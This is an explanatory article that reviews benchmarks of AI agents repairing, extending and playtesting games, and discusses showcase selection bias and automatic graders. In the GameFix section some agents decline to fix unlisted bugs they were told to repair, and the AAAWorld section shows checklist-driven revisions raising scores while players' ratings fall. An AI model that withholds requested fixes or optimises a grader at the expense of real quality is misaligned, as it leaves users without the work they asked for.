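For GameFix, the repair test in *GameXpert-Bench*, Chen and colleagues put 19 to 27 bugs into each of 50 levels from working browser games. Most of the bugs change only a line or two of code, and many have no visible effect until someone plays. Real games seldom have so many bugs at once, but the team wanted to see how long an agent would keep looking. They kept the levels secret because, in a trial with 50 open-source games, some models seemed to have memorized the original code.

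Each agent repaired every level under two conditions. In one, it got a numbered list of all the bugs. In the other, it got only the complaints about matters of taste, such as odd art choices, and a warning that other strange behaviour remained. It had to find the clear faults itself, such as reversed controls or an impassable obstacle. The score counted every bug in both conditions.

A program then played the repaired level. A bug counted as fixed only if the broken behaviour worked again and the related behaviour still worked.

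Chen and colleagues report their main result as a score that gives credit only for nearly complete repairs. For each whole number from 90 to 100, they calculated the share of tasks in which the agent fixed at least that percentage of the bugs, then averaged the 11 shares. On a level with 20 bugs, fixing all 20 earns full credit, 19 earns six elevenths, 18 earns one eleventh, and 17 earns nothing.

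The table gives results for eight of the models, averaged over three runs of 100 tasks. The last column shows how many percentage points the average share of bugs fixed fell without the list.

| Model | Strict score | Tasks with every bug fixed | Tasks with at least 90% fixed | Drop without the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0 | 22.3 | 68.3 | 7.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.7 | 18.0 | 60.3 | 8.4 |
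| GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex | 29.1 | 17.0 | 55.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.0 | 7.0 | 34.3 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 | 5.0 | 32.3 | 13.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 14.0 | 5.0 | 32.7 | 19.6 |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.4 | 5.3 | 29.3 | 20.2 |
| Hy3 | 6.0 | 1.3 | 16.0 | 32.8 |

Opus 5's score of 39.0 understates its performance, since it fixed at least 90% of the bugs in about two thirds of the tasks. But it fixed all of them in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and a single remaining bug can make a level impossible to finish.

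The best and worst models were about 13 points apart with the full list and about 38 points apart without it. Most current models can therefore fix a bug in a small browser game once somebody has described it, and they differ mainly in how well they find bugs.

### Found but not fixed

Part of the drop came from weaker models stopping their search for bugs too soon. On one level, Hy3 fixed 96.2% of the bugs with the list and 34.6% without it.

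Other models found bugs but didn't fix them. On one level, Claude Opus 4.8 found roughly the same faults with and without the list, but without it the model treated some of them as deliberate design choices, and its score fell from 100 to 59.3. GLM 5.2 noticed that an entire enemy system didn't work but left it unrepaired because it interpreted the task as requiring minimal changes. Its score on that level fell from 100 to 26.9. Hy3 skipped one fault and gave as its reason that the fault was "not among the five items you listed".

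This caution can be sensible in ordinary work, where a developer who asks for one fix may be annoyed by ten others and an odd jump height may be intentional. But here the agents had been told that unlisted faults remained and that they should repair them. A developer who wants a general clean-up should ask for one explicitly and describe how the game is meant to play, because the code alone doesn't always show whether a strange value is a mistake.

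The correct value can also be hard to recover. If a bug changes the strength of gravity, the old number is no longer in the code. Opus 5 sometimes worked out such values from other parts of the game. In one case, it set the damping, which slows the character down, so that the top speed matched a speed given elsewhere. DeepSeek V4 Flash more often picked a number meant to make the game playable, and it was often wrong.

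A repair can also break something else. Hy3 fixed a cable car's trigger but removed a condition the original code needed, and a test of whether the player could move forward then failed.

### Repairs guided by a player's report

The repair test in *SWE-Game*, by a different team also led by a Chen, is closer to how most bugs reach a developer. The team planted faults in 83 versions of their Godot games. Each agent received the faulty project, the game's requirements and a report describing what went wrong from a player's point of view, without naming a file or line of code. Some faults needed matching changes in several places. The team also added harmless edits that looked suspicious, to catch agents that changed whatever looked odd.

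A program ran the same scenes in the original, faulty and repaired versions. The score is the share of broken behaviour that the agent restored, multiplied by a separate mark for leaving everything else intact. An agent that restores 80% of the broken behaviour and keeps 80% of the rest intact scores 64 out of 100.

Claude Opus 5 scored 83.46, far ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna at 58.05 and Grok 4.6 at 52.44. The other three models scored between 26 and 28. The six models differed most in whether they fixed the reported problem. Opus 5 restored 90.2% of the broken behaviour, compared with 69.6% for Luna and 35.3% for MiniMax M3. Even MiniMax M3 kept about three quarters of the other behaviour the team checked, though losing a quarter is still a lot of damage for a repair.

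Opus 5's 83.46 here and its 39.0 on GameFix aren't on the same scale, because the first is an average that gives partial credit, while the second counts only tasks with at least 90% of their bugs fixed. In both tests, a description of the symptoms helps a great deal, even if the person who writes it has never seen the code.

### Six requests in a row

Improving a game is less clear-cut than repairing it, because there may be many good ways to make a fight tenser or a menu clearer. The third part of *GameXpert-Bench*, called GameOpt, gives an agent a playable browser game and six requests, one after another. The requests cover gameplay, levels, balance, art, the interface and sound. Many came from real sessions between people and coding agents, and a language model wrote others to fill the gaps. The agent always continues from its own last version, so earlier mistakes stay in the game unless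 it fixes them.

In a street-racing game, for example, the requests were roughly these:

1. Give all the menus and displays a dark arcade style.
2. Stop cars driving through walls.
3. Make the invisible boundaries visible.
4. Add more maps and let the player choose one.
5. Rebalance the six cars, because one is nearly the best at everything.
6. Add a volume control, and stop the noise of breaking objects piling up into a crackle.

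An automatic judge examined only the final version of each game, using 701 criteria for 17 games. It deducted points for features that had worked at the start but no longer did. Chen and colleagues gave more weight to harder criteria. A criterion met by a third of attempts counts about 16 times as much as one met by 90%, and one met by every attempt has no weight.

Claude Opus 5 scored 93.96, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 89.31 and Kimi K3 with 84.66. The lowest of the 15 models scored 35.89. A strong agent can therefore carry out six requests in a row and keep most of the results working. But nobody rated how enjoyable the games were. Opus 5 scored 100 for art because it met all the weighted criteria, such as a consistent style across screens, so the score doesn't mean the art was perfect.

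The models averaged 66.11 for balance and 66.36 for levels, compared with 81.97 for sound. A volume control either works or doesn't, but balance and level design depend on many parts of a game working together. For example, raising one car's top speed changes only one number, but it can make another car pointless.

Scores were lowest for the third and fourth requests and recovered after that. The type of request may explain this pattern, because the third was usually about balance and the last was always about sound. A fair test of whether agents lose track halfway through and then improve would put the requests in a different order for each game.

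In one failure, MiniMax M3 wrote the new arcade style for a game but left out the closing style tag, which tells a browser where the style instructions end. The browser then failed to build the rest of the page and the game's script never ran, so the player saw a blank screen even though all the requested work was in the files. Opening the page once would have exposed the fault.

### Four rounds with different kinds of feedback

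Unlike these tests, *AAAWorld* asked players whether the games had improved, in an experiment on the 15 Challenge tasks. GPT-6 Astra built each game in two harnesses, Codex and OpenCode, which gave 30 first builds. It then developed each build into four separate versions, each with a different kind of feedback, and revised each version three times, producing 360 revised games.

- With fixed instructions, the agent worked through the same three stages for every game, with some details filled in to suit it: extend a particular mechanic, then test the game in a browser, then polish it.
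- With automatic reports, it received the score from a checklist of 41 functions and details of every check that the game had failed or that the tester could not confirm.
- With developers' comments, it received short criticisms from at least three experienced developers, such as "The level is too simple; improve core gameplay and 3D models."
- With players' comments, it received the average ratings and a summary of what playtesters had written.

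Playtesters gave every version an overall rating and four grades, as in the main study, without knowing which round or kind of feedback had produced it. Of the 120 grades for the first builds, 32 were below B, the middle grade. The table compares the fourth round with the first, averaged over the two harnesses.

| Feedback | Change in players' rating | Change in automatic score | Low grades raised to B or better (of 32) | Good grades kept (of 88) |
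|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | −0.25 | +2.30 | 24 | 68 |
| Automatic reports | −3.35 | +3.97 | 7 | 60 |
| Developers' comments | +3.21 | +2.51 | 26 | 82 |
| Players' comments | +5.06 | +2.93 | 29 | 80 |

On average, the automatic reports raised the automatic score the most, but they also produced the only substantial fall in the players' rating. The rating fell in both harnesses, by 3.72 points in Codex and 2.97 in OpenCode.

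The fixed instructions are a useful comparison because they contain no scores or comments on what the agent had built. With them, the agent still raised 24 of the 32 low grades, some probably by chance, since a game that gets an unusually low grade once tends to do better next time. But it also lost 20 good grades. Three more rounds of work can therefore make a game worse, and people's comments seem to have helped partly by steering the agent away from harmful changes.

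Games revised using players' comments may have scored higher partly because some raters liked seeing their own suggestions carried out. Of the 420 ratings that those games received in the fourth round, 159 came from people who had commented on an earlier version of the same game. When the team excluded these people, the lead over automatic reports shrank from 8.92 to 3.67 points in Codex and from 7.89 to 5.01 in OpenCode. The lead is probably real, but smaller than it appears when all ratings are counted.

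### How a higher score can make a worse game

The checklist covers whether the page loads, the keys respond, the game restarts cleanly and the picture moves smoothly. It measures little about whether the game is pleasant to play. A racing game gets the marks for working keys if each key has its own effect, so it could get them even if the car is miserable to steer.

GPT-6 Astra's first builds scored about 88 out of 100 on this list, so the reports the agent received focused on the last dozen points. These could be for touch controls, window resizing or a restart button, which a player at a computer might not notice. Each edit could also disturb the speed, camera or timing of a game that people had found playable. The agent was told to preserve working features, but it could only protect those it recognised as working, and nothing in the reports showed that players liked the steering.

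This explanation came after the fact, but the grades are consistent with it. Of the 22 playability grades that started at B or better, only nine were still B or better after three rounds of automatic reports.

The players' comments dealt with different problems, including some that affected play from the first minute. In the game based on *Need for Speed Unbound*, they led the agent to correct the reversed steering and add arrows showing the way. In one based on *The Great Ace Attorney Chronicles*, a courtroom mystery, the agent restored cross-examinations lasting several rounds.

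### Agents as playtesters

Human playtesters are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to replace them with agents. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had one agent write a browser game and another play it. The second agent used the mouse and keyboard and could see only the screen, not the code or the marking criteria. It wrote a summary and a list of suggested fixes. For example, if the enemies stood still when they should have patrolled, it suggested checking what was meant to start the patrol. The first agent decided which suggestions to follow.

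The team first checked that agents could play well enough to be useful. GPT-5.4 completed 82% of about 120 levels from 20 browser games within 20 tries, compared with 92% for people. Within five tries, GPT-5.4 completed 67% and people completed 83%.

The method was then tested on 200 games with three models from the first half of 2026. A separate judge, GPT-5.5, played each resulting game and checked it against criteria written by people.

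| Method | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| One attempt, without running the game | 29.7% |
| OpenGame, which builds and runs the game but does not play it | 52.2% |
| One agent writes and another plays | 66.8% |

The 14.6-point gain over OpenGame is not entirely due to playing, because the new system also kept a memory of problems and solutions from earlier games. Still, scores rose from the first round to the third. Early rounds mostly exposed basic faults, such as controls that did nothing, while later rounds dealt with smaller matters, such as visual effects. Some games gained ten points or less and soon stopped improving.

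The judge's verdicts matched people's on 87.9% of the criteria, nearly as often as people agreed with one another. But the criteria cover behaviour, such as enemies moving towards the player, and not whether fighting those enemies is fun.

### Playtesting with a way back

Dong and colleagues designed a stricter routine called Game Completion Boost, a set of instructions and small programs that an agent uses while building a game. The agent first turns the design document into checkpoints, such as opening a door or reaching the second level, and notes which depend on others. It then tries to reach each checkpoint using the ordinary controls. It compares the screen with the game's internal values before and after an action, which can reveal a trap that goes off on floor that looks safe.

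When a checkpoint fails, the agent saves a copy of the project and tries a repair. It keeps the change only if the failed checkpoint now passes and every checkpoint that had passed before still does. If the repair breaks something that worked, the routine restores the saved copy, and the agent has to try a different idea. At the end, the agent plays through the whole game and, if the design requires it, closes and reopens the game.

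The team tested the routine on 15 of their hardest games, three for each of five engines. The agents had the same hour as before, which had to include all the extra testing. The scores are out of 90 and come from running the games.

| Model, in Codex | Without the routine | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.6 | 71.6 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0 | 41.1 | +14.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.7 | 34.0 | +24.3 |

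Dong and colleagues compared the routine's results with the best of each model's three ordinary attempts at a game, so an unusually weak attempt can't explain the gains. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved most in restarts, saves and level changes, while the two weaker models improved most in the amount of required content and in the rules. The test doesn't show how much each part of the routine (planning, playing and restoring) contributed.

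They left out GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in their main study. It might gain less from several rounds because its games have fewer basic faults to find, but it might also gain a good deal, since its games averaged only 65 of 90 points.

### Working as specified and being good to play

Automatic checks helped in Dong and colleagues' experiment and did harm in *AAAWorld*, but the two experiments measured different things. Dong and colleagues measured how much of what a design document specified worked when a program played the game, while *AAAWorld*'s playtesters judged how close a game came to a professional one. Fixing a second level that wouldn't open can raise a game's score on the first measure by 20 points, but the game may still be dull.

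The games also started in different states. Most of what GPT-5.6 Terra had to build was missing or broken, so almost any successful repair would improve both the score and the game for players. GPT-6 Astra's games in AAAWorld already passed most of the automatic checks, and their low ratings came from weaknesses that those checks hardly covered.

Dong and colleagues' agents also drew up checkpoints from the rules of the particular game, while AAAWorld's agents used one general list for every type of game. Only Dong and colleagues' agents had a routine that undid a repair when it broke something. Each of these differences could have affected the results, but nobody can yet say which mattered most because the two experiments had no model in common.

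The gains from Game Completion Boost are good evidence that planned playtesting makes games more complete, but not that it makes them more enjoyable. Asking people to play the games would be an easy way to find out more, but no one has done this yet.

### What human direction adds

People can currently help most by playing the game and saying what is wrong with it, even if they don't know how to fix it. Agents repaired bugs far more reliably when they had a description of the bug, and GPT-6 Astra made better games when it knew what players disliked. Such feedback may also explain why engineers who directed coding agents could produce nearly faultless reference games.

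Developers' comments improved whatever was weakest in the first build slightly more than players' comments did, and led to the fewest drops in grade from one round to the next. In a game based on the rhythm game *Thumper*, developers' comments led to a tutorial that waits for the player to press a key at the right moment, and the rating rose from 31.8 to 47.3. Players' comments on the same build led to a timing gauge and a bright ring around successful hits, and the rating rose to 41.4. Over all the games, however, players' comments produced the larger gain, mainly because they also made the games more stable.

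A solo developer can't expect the same results from one opinion, because the agent received a summary of many players' views or notes from several developers, which filters out individual taste. Programmers such as Simon Willison report good results from directing an agent alone, even with a request as vague as making a game more fun, but Willison was trying to please himself.

The comments also came from sessions that lasted little more than a minute. That is too short to expose most faults in balance and level design, the areas where the agents in GameOpt were weakest. Nobody has tested how well agents respond to comments from someone who has played for hours.

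Three rounds of players' comments also didn't turn mediocre games into good ones. GPT-6 Astra's average in OpenCode rose from 41.9 to 46.8, still below the 50 points that mark a recognisable, playable core. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46.7 on the same 15 tasks at its first attempt, so switching models helped about as much as three rounds of playtesting and took much less work.

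## Do showcases and automatic scores overstate quality?

Most people first see a model-made game in a post or video, where someone has chosen what to show. Researchers avoid part of this problem by scoring every attempt, but many use programs or other models to do the scoring. A high score from these doesn't always mean people like the game.

### What a showcase can leave out

A truthful showcase can still mislead. For example, viewers of a video can't tell whether the game responds to the player. In *SWE-Game*, Chen and colleagues give the example of a platform game that shows its spikes correctly but lets the character walk through them unharmed. A longer video may not help. *RTSGameBench* (2026), a study that includes generated strategy games, points out that victory and defeat happen only in particular situations, which a single playthrough may never reach.

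A request for a well-known game such as *Snake* is an easier test than a request for something new, because models have probably seen many versions of *Snake* in training.

A maker may also leave out what the model received besides the prompt. In *SWE-Game*, Chen and colleagues had two models build 41 games from a short brief, with and without a video of the original game. With the video, GPT-5.6 Luna's score for visual presentation rose by 6.5 points out of 100, and its score for content fell by 6.0. Claude Opus 5's score for visual presentation rose by 9.0 points, and its score for content fell by 9.9. An undisclosed video could therefore make a showcased game look better than one built from the brief alone, but with less in it.

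Human help may be the most important thing that showcases leave out. In tests by Dong and colleagues, games that engineers made with coding agents averaged 87.3 out of 90 for how well they worked, while games that GPT-6 Astra made alone averaged 65.0. A post could truthfully say that an agent wrote the code for one of the engineers' games and not mention the hours an engineer spent on it.

### The best of ten attempts

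Even without human help, a maker can get an impressive result by trying repeatedly. In Dong and colleagues' test of complete games, 16% of runs produced a game with a reachable ending. If every run had that chance and the runs were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is one minus the chance that all ten fail:

1 − (1 − 0.16)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 82.5%

The scores also varied when the same agent built the same game again, with an average standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 8.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten builds will on average score about 13 points, or 1.54 standard deviations, above the mean.

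| Runs | At least one reaches the ending | At least one is fully solved | Best score above the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 4.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 40.7% | 11.5% | 7.1 |
| 10 | 82.5% | 33.5% | 12.9 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 98.3% | 21.1 |

These figures are rough, partly because the 16% is an average over strong and weak agents. The games also differ in difficulty, which makes repeated attempts at one game less useful. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a fifth of the games and never on the rest. Its average is still 16%, but ten attempts at a randomly chosen game would produce at least one success only about 20% of the time.

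The maker can get around this by trying ten different games. In the same example, each randomly chosen game has a 16% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success returns to 82.5%. Choosing which game to show can therefore help more than choosing the best attempt at one game.

Adding the 13 points gained by selecting the best attempt would raise GPT-6 Astra's average from 65.0 to about 78, still below the engineers' 87.3. Selecting from a hundred attempts instead of ten would add only eight more points.

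Research papers also contain selected examples. In *AAAWorld*, the *Thumper* game gained 15.5 points from developers' comments, but the average gain in the same harness was 3.9 points by the fourth round. Readers can see that the example is unusual because the paper also gives the average, which social media posts rarely do.

Selection can also make a method look worse than it is. Dong and colleagues compared their playtesting routine with the best of three ordinary runs. By the arithmetic above, taking the best of three would typically raise the baseline score by about seven points, so the routine's measured gains are, if anything, too low.

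### Games made with early access

Some of the first games made with a new model come from people who tried it before its release. A company can choose testers who are likely to use the model well, and nobody else can check their results until the model comes out. The testers' posts about these games are therefore much like launch demonstrations, even though the company didn't write them.

Ethan Mollick, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school, disclosed in the first sentence of *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (2026) that he had early access to Claude Fable 5. He called the model a real leap over everything he had used before. Two days later, the newsletter BriefsFinance (2026) reported that he had made several playable games, including *Snake*, from one prompt each and that the model "barely needed help".

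The newsletter's summary also mentions runs of up to a dozen hours and instructions several pages long. "One prompt" can therefore mean a sentence and a few minutes of work, or a detailed design and half a day of work. Readers need to know what the instructions contained and how long the model worked, as well as how often a person gave instructions.

### The birthday game

*Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game* (Toumbourou, 2026) gives a fuller account. Around January 2026, Lex Toumbourou's young nephew asked him for a beat 'em up, a game in which heroes fight through crowds of enemies. The boy had drawn twelve bosses and five heroes based on the family, including the dog, and had outlined a story about rescuing a puppy.

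Toumbourou finished a first version in June, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, starting from a template for side-scrolling games. It worked but "wasn't worth playing for more than a couple of minutes". In November he got early access to Fable 5.2 and a suggestion to try it on his most ambitious project. He gave it one long prompt before going to bed.

Toumbourou asked Claude to finish the existing game and make it as fun as possible, in a prompt he published in full. He gave Claude the scanned drawings, access to an OpenAI image generator and an ElevenLabs sound generator, and permission to use anything it found online. By morning, Claude had thrown away most of the old code and generated about 175 images and 140 audio clips. It had also added cutscenes, crates to smash and an ending, none of which he had requested. According to its logs, Claude tested all twelve stages with a bot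 it wrote, then checked screenshots for problems. Agents working alone rarely test their games so thoroughly.

"One-shotted" is only a partly fair description. One prompt did produce the overnight version, but Claude had drawings that supplied the cast, the bosses and the outline of the story, which are some of the hardest things to invent. The image generator also contributed to the game's looks. The old code probably contributed little, since Claude replaced most of it.

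The children played the game the next day and asked for more, so Claude gave one hero a Hulk transformation and another a stronger weapon. The family then added uncles, aunts, grandparents and a great-grandmother, each with a special move, and Claude redrew the cutscenes to include them. The playable version Toumbourou links to probably contains these changes, so it probably took many prompts to make.

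The family's enjoyment is real evidence, and they played for much longer than the 73 seconds of a typical *AAAWorld* session. But they were unusually easy to please because the game starred them, and a stranger might be less excited to unlock a character based on the family's grandmother.

The comparison with June may be the most informative part of the account. The same person worked from the same drawings, but the June game bored people within minutes, while children played the later one into the evening. The change of model was probably the main reason, though the new prompt may also have helped.

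### A score of 85 and a rating of 40

Tests that count every attempt avoid selection bias, but their results depend on the grader. The 979 playable builds in *AAAWorld* averaged 84.84 out of 100 on an automatic checklist but only 39.86 in the players' ratings.

The players were comparing each game with a commercial one, so that gap doesn't prove the checklist was wrong. The checklist gives 40 of its 100 points for starting up, drawing a picture and getting the player into the game, so a game can earn those points without doing anything interesting.

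A better test is whether ranking the games by checklist score gives the same order as ranking them by player rating. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means there is no relation, and −1 means the order is reversed. The correlation was 0.174 across all the playable builds and 0.025 across the 715 builds that scored at least 80 on the checklist. Among games that basically worked, checklist scores had almost no relation to player ratings.

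In a test using a game based on *Gang Beasts*, in which clumsy fighters brawl on a rooftop, Claude Opus 5.5's version got a higher checklist score than GPT-6 Astra's, but players preferred Astra's. The camera may be one reason, since the checklist gives only two points for a usable camera and lighting together. As the opening countdown reached two, Astra's version showed the whole rooftop, while Opus 5.5's had the camera close to the fighters.

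Players also disagreed with one another, but not enough to explain the weak correlation. Based on the paper's measure of how reliable the average ratings were, the correlation would rise only from 0.17 to about 0.20 if the ratings had no noise.

The checklist is still useful for finding broken games. It gave a score of zero to the 31 builds that failed to start, and any player would have agreed, but the correlation leaves those builds out.

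### Why another test found strong agreement

By contrast, Chen and colleagues found in *GameXpert-Bench* that automatic scores correlated strongly with human scores. They averaged each model's automatic and human scores separately over 97 games, then compared the two averages across 15 models. The rank correlation was 0.832, and the ordinary correlation, which also reflects the size of the differences, was 0.898.

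Both results can be right, because averages hide differences between individual games. Suppose each game's automatic score and human score both depend on the model's general ability, plus unrelated effects that are different for each game. If these effects vary *v* times as much as ability does (measured as variance, the square of the standard deviation), the correlation between averages over *n* games is:

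r = 1 / (1 + v/n)

With *v* at 4.75, the correlation is 0.17 for single games and 0.95 for averages over 97 games, because averaging mostly cancels out the unrelated effects and preserves the differences in ability.

The *AAAWorld* results show the same pattern. For the eight models' average scores on the Easy tasks, the rank correlation between the checklist and players is 0.81. Games that failed to start raise this correlation because they count as zero on both scales. Even so, the checklist reversed the players' order for the top two models, placing Opus 5.5 ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

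The two studies also compared different sets of models. *GameXpert-Bench* included both strong and weak models, which any reasonable test should tell apart. In *AAAWorld*, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 made all the builds for the Challenge tasks, which were more than half of the study's builds. The rank correlation on those tasks was only 0.034.

Even when two models have similar average automatic scores, people may rate their games quite differently. In *GameXpert-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4-Flash had automatic averages of 67.0 and 65.0, but their human averages were 73.0 and 60.8.

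What people are asked to judge also matters. *GameAnything* (2026) tested an automatic evaluator that replays recorded input, plays the game independently and then settles disagreements between the two. On 40 individual games from six models, its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with those of two human graders, and it ranked the models in the same order. But the graders used the same written criteria and evidence from play as the evaluator, so the agreement shows that an automatic evaluator can apply a rubric much as people do, not that players would enjoy the games with the highest scores.

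An automatic score can help a developer choose a model, but it is a poor way to choose the best of that model's games. With a correlation of 0.17, picking the game with the highest checklist score out of ten would bring only about a sixth of the improvement over a random pick that players could get by picking their favourite.

### Running the game or watching a video

Automatic graders also differ in how well they check simple facts, such as whether a spike hurts the character. In *SWE-Game*, people labelled 1,200 statements about 100 games as true or false. Chen and colleagues then compared two graders: a program that ran each game and read its internal values, and a vision-language judge that watched a video.

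| Result | Program that runs the game | Judge that watches a video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour accepted | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Faults detected | 94.3% | 75.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.6% | 78.4% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two rows. It is more informative than the share of correct answers because, as Luo and colleagues point out in their survey, a judge that usually approves can look accurate when faults are rare. If nine out of ten features work, a judge that approves everything is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50% because it catches no faults.

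The video judge missed about a quarter of the faults, so a score based on video can make a game look more reliable than it is. The program missed only 43 of 748 faults, but it rejected 41 of the 452 behaviours that people considered correct, so automatic checks can also make a game look worse than it is.

Dong and colleagues tested their evaluator by deliberately breaking each of their 50 reference games in four ways, for example by damaging a save or the move between levels. The evaluator caught all 200 faults. Faults that agents make by accident may be harder to catch, but the test shows that the evaluator doesn't pass every game.

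Video judges are much better at assessing how a game looks. On 200 clips in *SWE-Game*, the judge's visual scores had a rank correlation of 0.829 with human ratings. A sensible test can therefore check the rules with a program, assess the visuals with a vision-language judge, and ask people whether the game is good.

### Starting the test at the boss fight

An agent that tests a game by playing it may never reach the part it needs to check. For example, an agent that can't beat the first level can't test the boss in the fifth. *GameGen-Verifier* (Jia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the running game's internal values. It can put the player in the boss's arena, with the boss present and health set to the right amount, without playing the earlier levels.

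A language model first breaks the game's specification into small checks, each with a starting state, a short series of actions and an expected result. To test a spike, for instance, the verifier could place a character with three health points beside it and press the right arrow briefly. The character should then have two health points. A vision-language model judges the result, and a program checks the game's internal values where possible. Each check runs in a separate copy of the game, so many can run at once.

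On 100 browser games, the method agreed with people's judgments up to 92.2% of the time. An agent that had to play its way to each feature reached 58.8%, even though it was told to cover them all. The method also took as little as a sixteenth of the time.

With this shortcut, a boss fight can pass its own check even if a locked door stops anyone from reaching the boss. Testers therefore have to check the route as well, as Dong and colleagues do with a full playthrough. Jia and colleagues' method also requires the game's source code, and a pass means only that the checks found no fault.

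### A reviewer trained on players' ratings

*AAAWorld* trained reviewer models to predict what players will think of a game, using recordings and ratings from 205 games, then tested them on builds of 25 others. Some reviewers saw 16 frames from a person's play session, while the rest had to play the game themselves.

| Reviewer | Average error, in points | Rank correlation with players | Clearly different pairs in the right order |
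|---|---|---|---|
| **Watching a person play** | | | |
| Trained 35B model | 7.45 | 0.383 | 77.4% |
| Same model, untrained | 30.47 | 0.380 | 77.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, untrained | 24.82 | 0.381 | 76.3% |
| **Playing the game itself** | | | |
| Trained 9B model | 7.85 | 0.322 | 69.8% |
| Same model, untrained | 34.62 | 0.268 | 61.4% |

The small average errors are easy to achieve because most ratings were fairly close together. On the first builds of the Challenge tasks, the ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 9 to 11 points, so a reviewer that gave every one of those games the average rating would have an average error of only about 7 to 8.5 points.

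How well a reviewer ranks the games is a better test, and training barely improved the rankings of the reviewer that watched people play. It had learned how high players' ratings usually are, but little more about which games they prefer. The reviewer that played the games itself did get better at ranking them, but it still misordered about 30% of the clearly different pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

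Such a reviewer could filter out the worst games in a large batch, but it can't replace players yet. If an agent used its scores to improve a game, the scores might rise while players' ratings fell, as happened with the automatic checklist. Luo and colleagues recommend testing any improvement with play situations the agent hasn't seen, separate checks in the engine and human review.

### What a selected game can prove

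One good showcase is enough to prove that a result is possible. If a model makes an enjoyable game with a proper ending, then at least one model can do so, however many attempts failed. Showcases are useful when models improve quickly, because careful tests take months and may cover only older models.

Users can try again too. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $11 to $14 for each game in Rašić's collection, so ten attempts at a similar game would cost $110 to $140, which is cheap compared with a programmer's time. A developer who needs only one good game may care more about the best of ten attempts than the average.

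If a model makes ten versions of a game and the best feature of the good one is how it feels to play, an automatic score probably won't identify it, so a person has to play all ten. That takes an evening for small games and much longer for a game with twelve stages. Repeated attempts are also less useful for a game that the model can't make at all.

A playable link makes a showcase much more convincing, because other people can find faults that a video doesn't show. A published prompt lets them repeat the test. Toumbourou provided both, as did Simon Willison for Tree Appreciator.

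### What makers should disclose

The most useful number for judging a showcase is how many attempts the maker made, including those with other prompts or game ideas. A success can look the same on video whether it took one attempt or fifty. A showcase is also better evidence if the maker chose the task before seeing any results. Toumbourou's nephew had designed his game months before Fable 5.2 existed, so his uncle couldn't pick an idea that happened to suit the model.

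To interpret the result, readers also need to know:

- the exact model, its settings, the harness and the date
- the full prompt and everything else the model received, such as existing code, templates, drawings, videos and ready-made assets
- which other AI systems made the pictures, models and sounds
- every later request or human edit, and whether the playable version includes them
- how long the work took and what it cost, including failed runs

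The last item matters because a success that appears to have taken little computation may have followed several failures that took a lot. *RTSGameBench* reports how much text the model processed because a generator may give up before finishing a game or succeed only after undoing a lot of work.

A single attempt, even fully disclosed, is weak evidence of how often a model succeeds, because a model that works only 5% of the time could still succeed on its first try. Three successes in three attempts, on tasks chosen in advance, would be much better evidence, because a model would need a success rate of about 37% to have even a one in twenty chance of that result. With an extra hour, the maker of a showcase could make it more informative by running two more prompts and publishing the results, including any failures.

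## What separates a playable game from one that can be sold?

Toumbourou's relatives were happy to play a game that starred them, but a stranger who pays $15 expects a game to run on an ordinary computer, last for hours and still open after the next update. Developers do most of the work needed to meet those expectations after they have a first playable version, and tests of coding agents cover little of it.

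### What a release needs

| A sold game needs | Closest test of agents | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of varied content | *GameRecreationBench* scores later levels and extra modes | Whether the game stays interesting |
| A steady frame rate | *AAAWorld*'s checklist includes smooth movement | Slow and old machines |
| Reliable saves | CEGame-Bench closes and reopens the game | Saves from an earlier version |
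| Controller support | None of the main tests | – |
| Accessibility | None of the main tests | – |
| Translation | None of the main tests | – |
| Console approval | None of the main tests | – |
| Online play | *GameEngineBench* has tasks in networked games | Building and running a whole online game |
| Code that people can maintain | *GameXpert-Bench* makes six requests in a row | Months of updates after launch |

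The main benchmarks for whole games leave out online play, live services (games that get new content for months or years after launch) and full-length production. About 490 typical sessions in *AAAWorld* add up to ten hours of play.

Running smoothly for a minute on one computer is also weak evidence of a steady frame rate. A game that shows 60 frames a second has 16.7 milliseconds to draw each one. If it freezes for a fifth of a second every ten seconds, it still averages about 59 frames a second, but a player halfway through a jump will notice the freeze.

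Rare faults are hard to find by testing. Suppose a fault destroys a save once in every 1,000 hours of play. Someone who tests the game for ten hours has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If 10,000 buyers play for ten hours each, it will destroy about 100 saves. Updates add another risk because the new version has to read files that the old one wrote. GPT-6 Astra's repair of a *Don't Starve Together* mod failed on old saves in a similar way.

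The main tests use a keyboard and mouse. A controller has no pointer, so the selection has to move through every menu in a clear order, and on-screen instructions have to show the right buttons. Accessibility includes subtitles, larger text, reassignable controls, and signals that don't depend on colour. An agent could probably add most of these options easily, but somebody who needs them should test them.

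Language models translate well, but the translated text also has to fit the space on screen. A German label can be much longer than the English one, and Chen and colleagues found signs of overlapping or cut-off menus in 15% of browser games even before translation.

Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo each check a game before it can appear on their consoles, including what happens if a controller loses power or the player puts the console to sleep. Many developers need this approval. In the survey *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), 47% of developers were making games for the PlayStation 5. The companies share their detailed rules and development hardware under confidentiality agreements, which makes it difficult to test agents publicly on these requirements.

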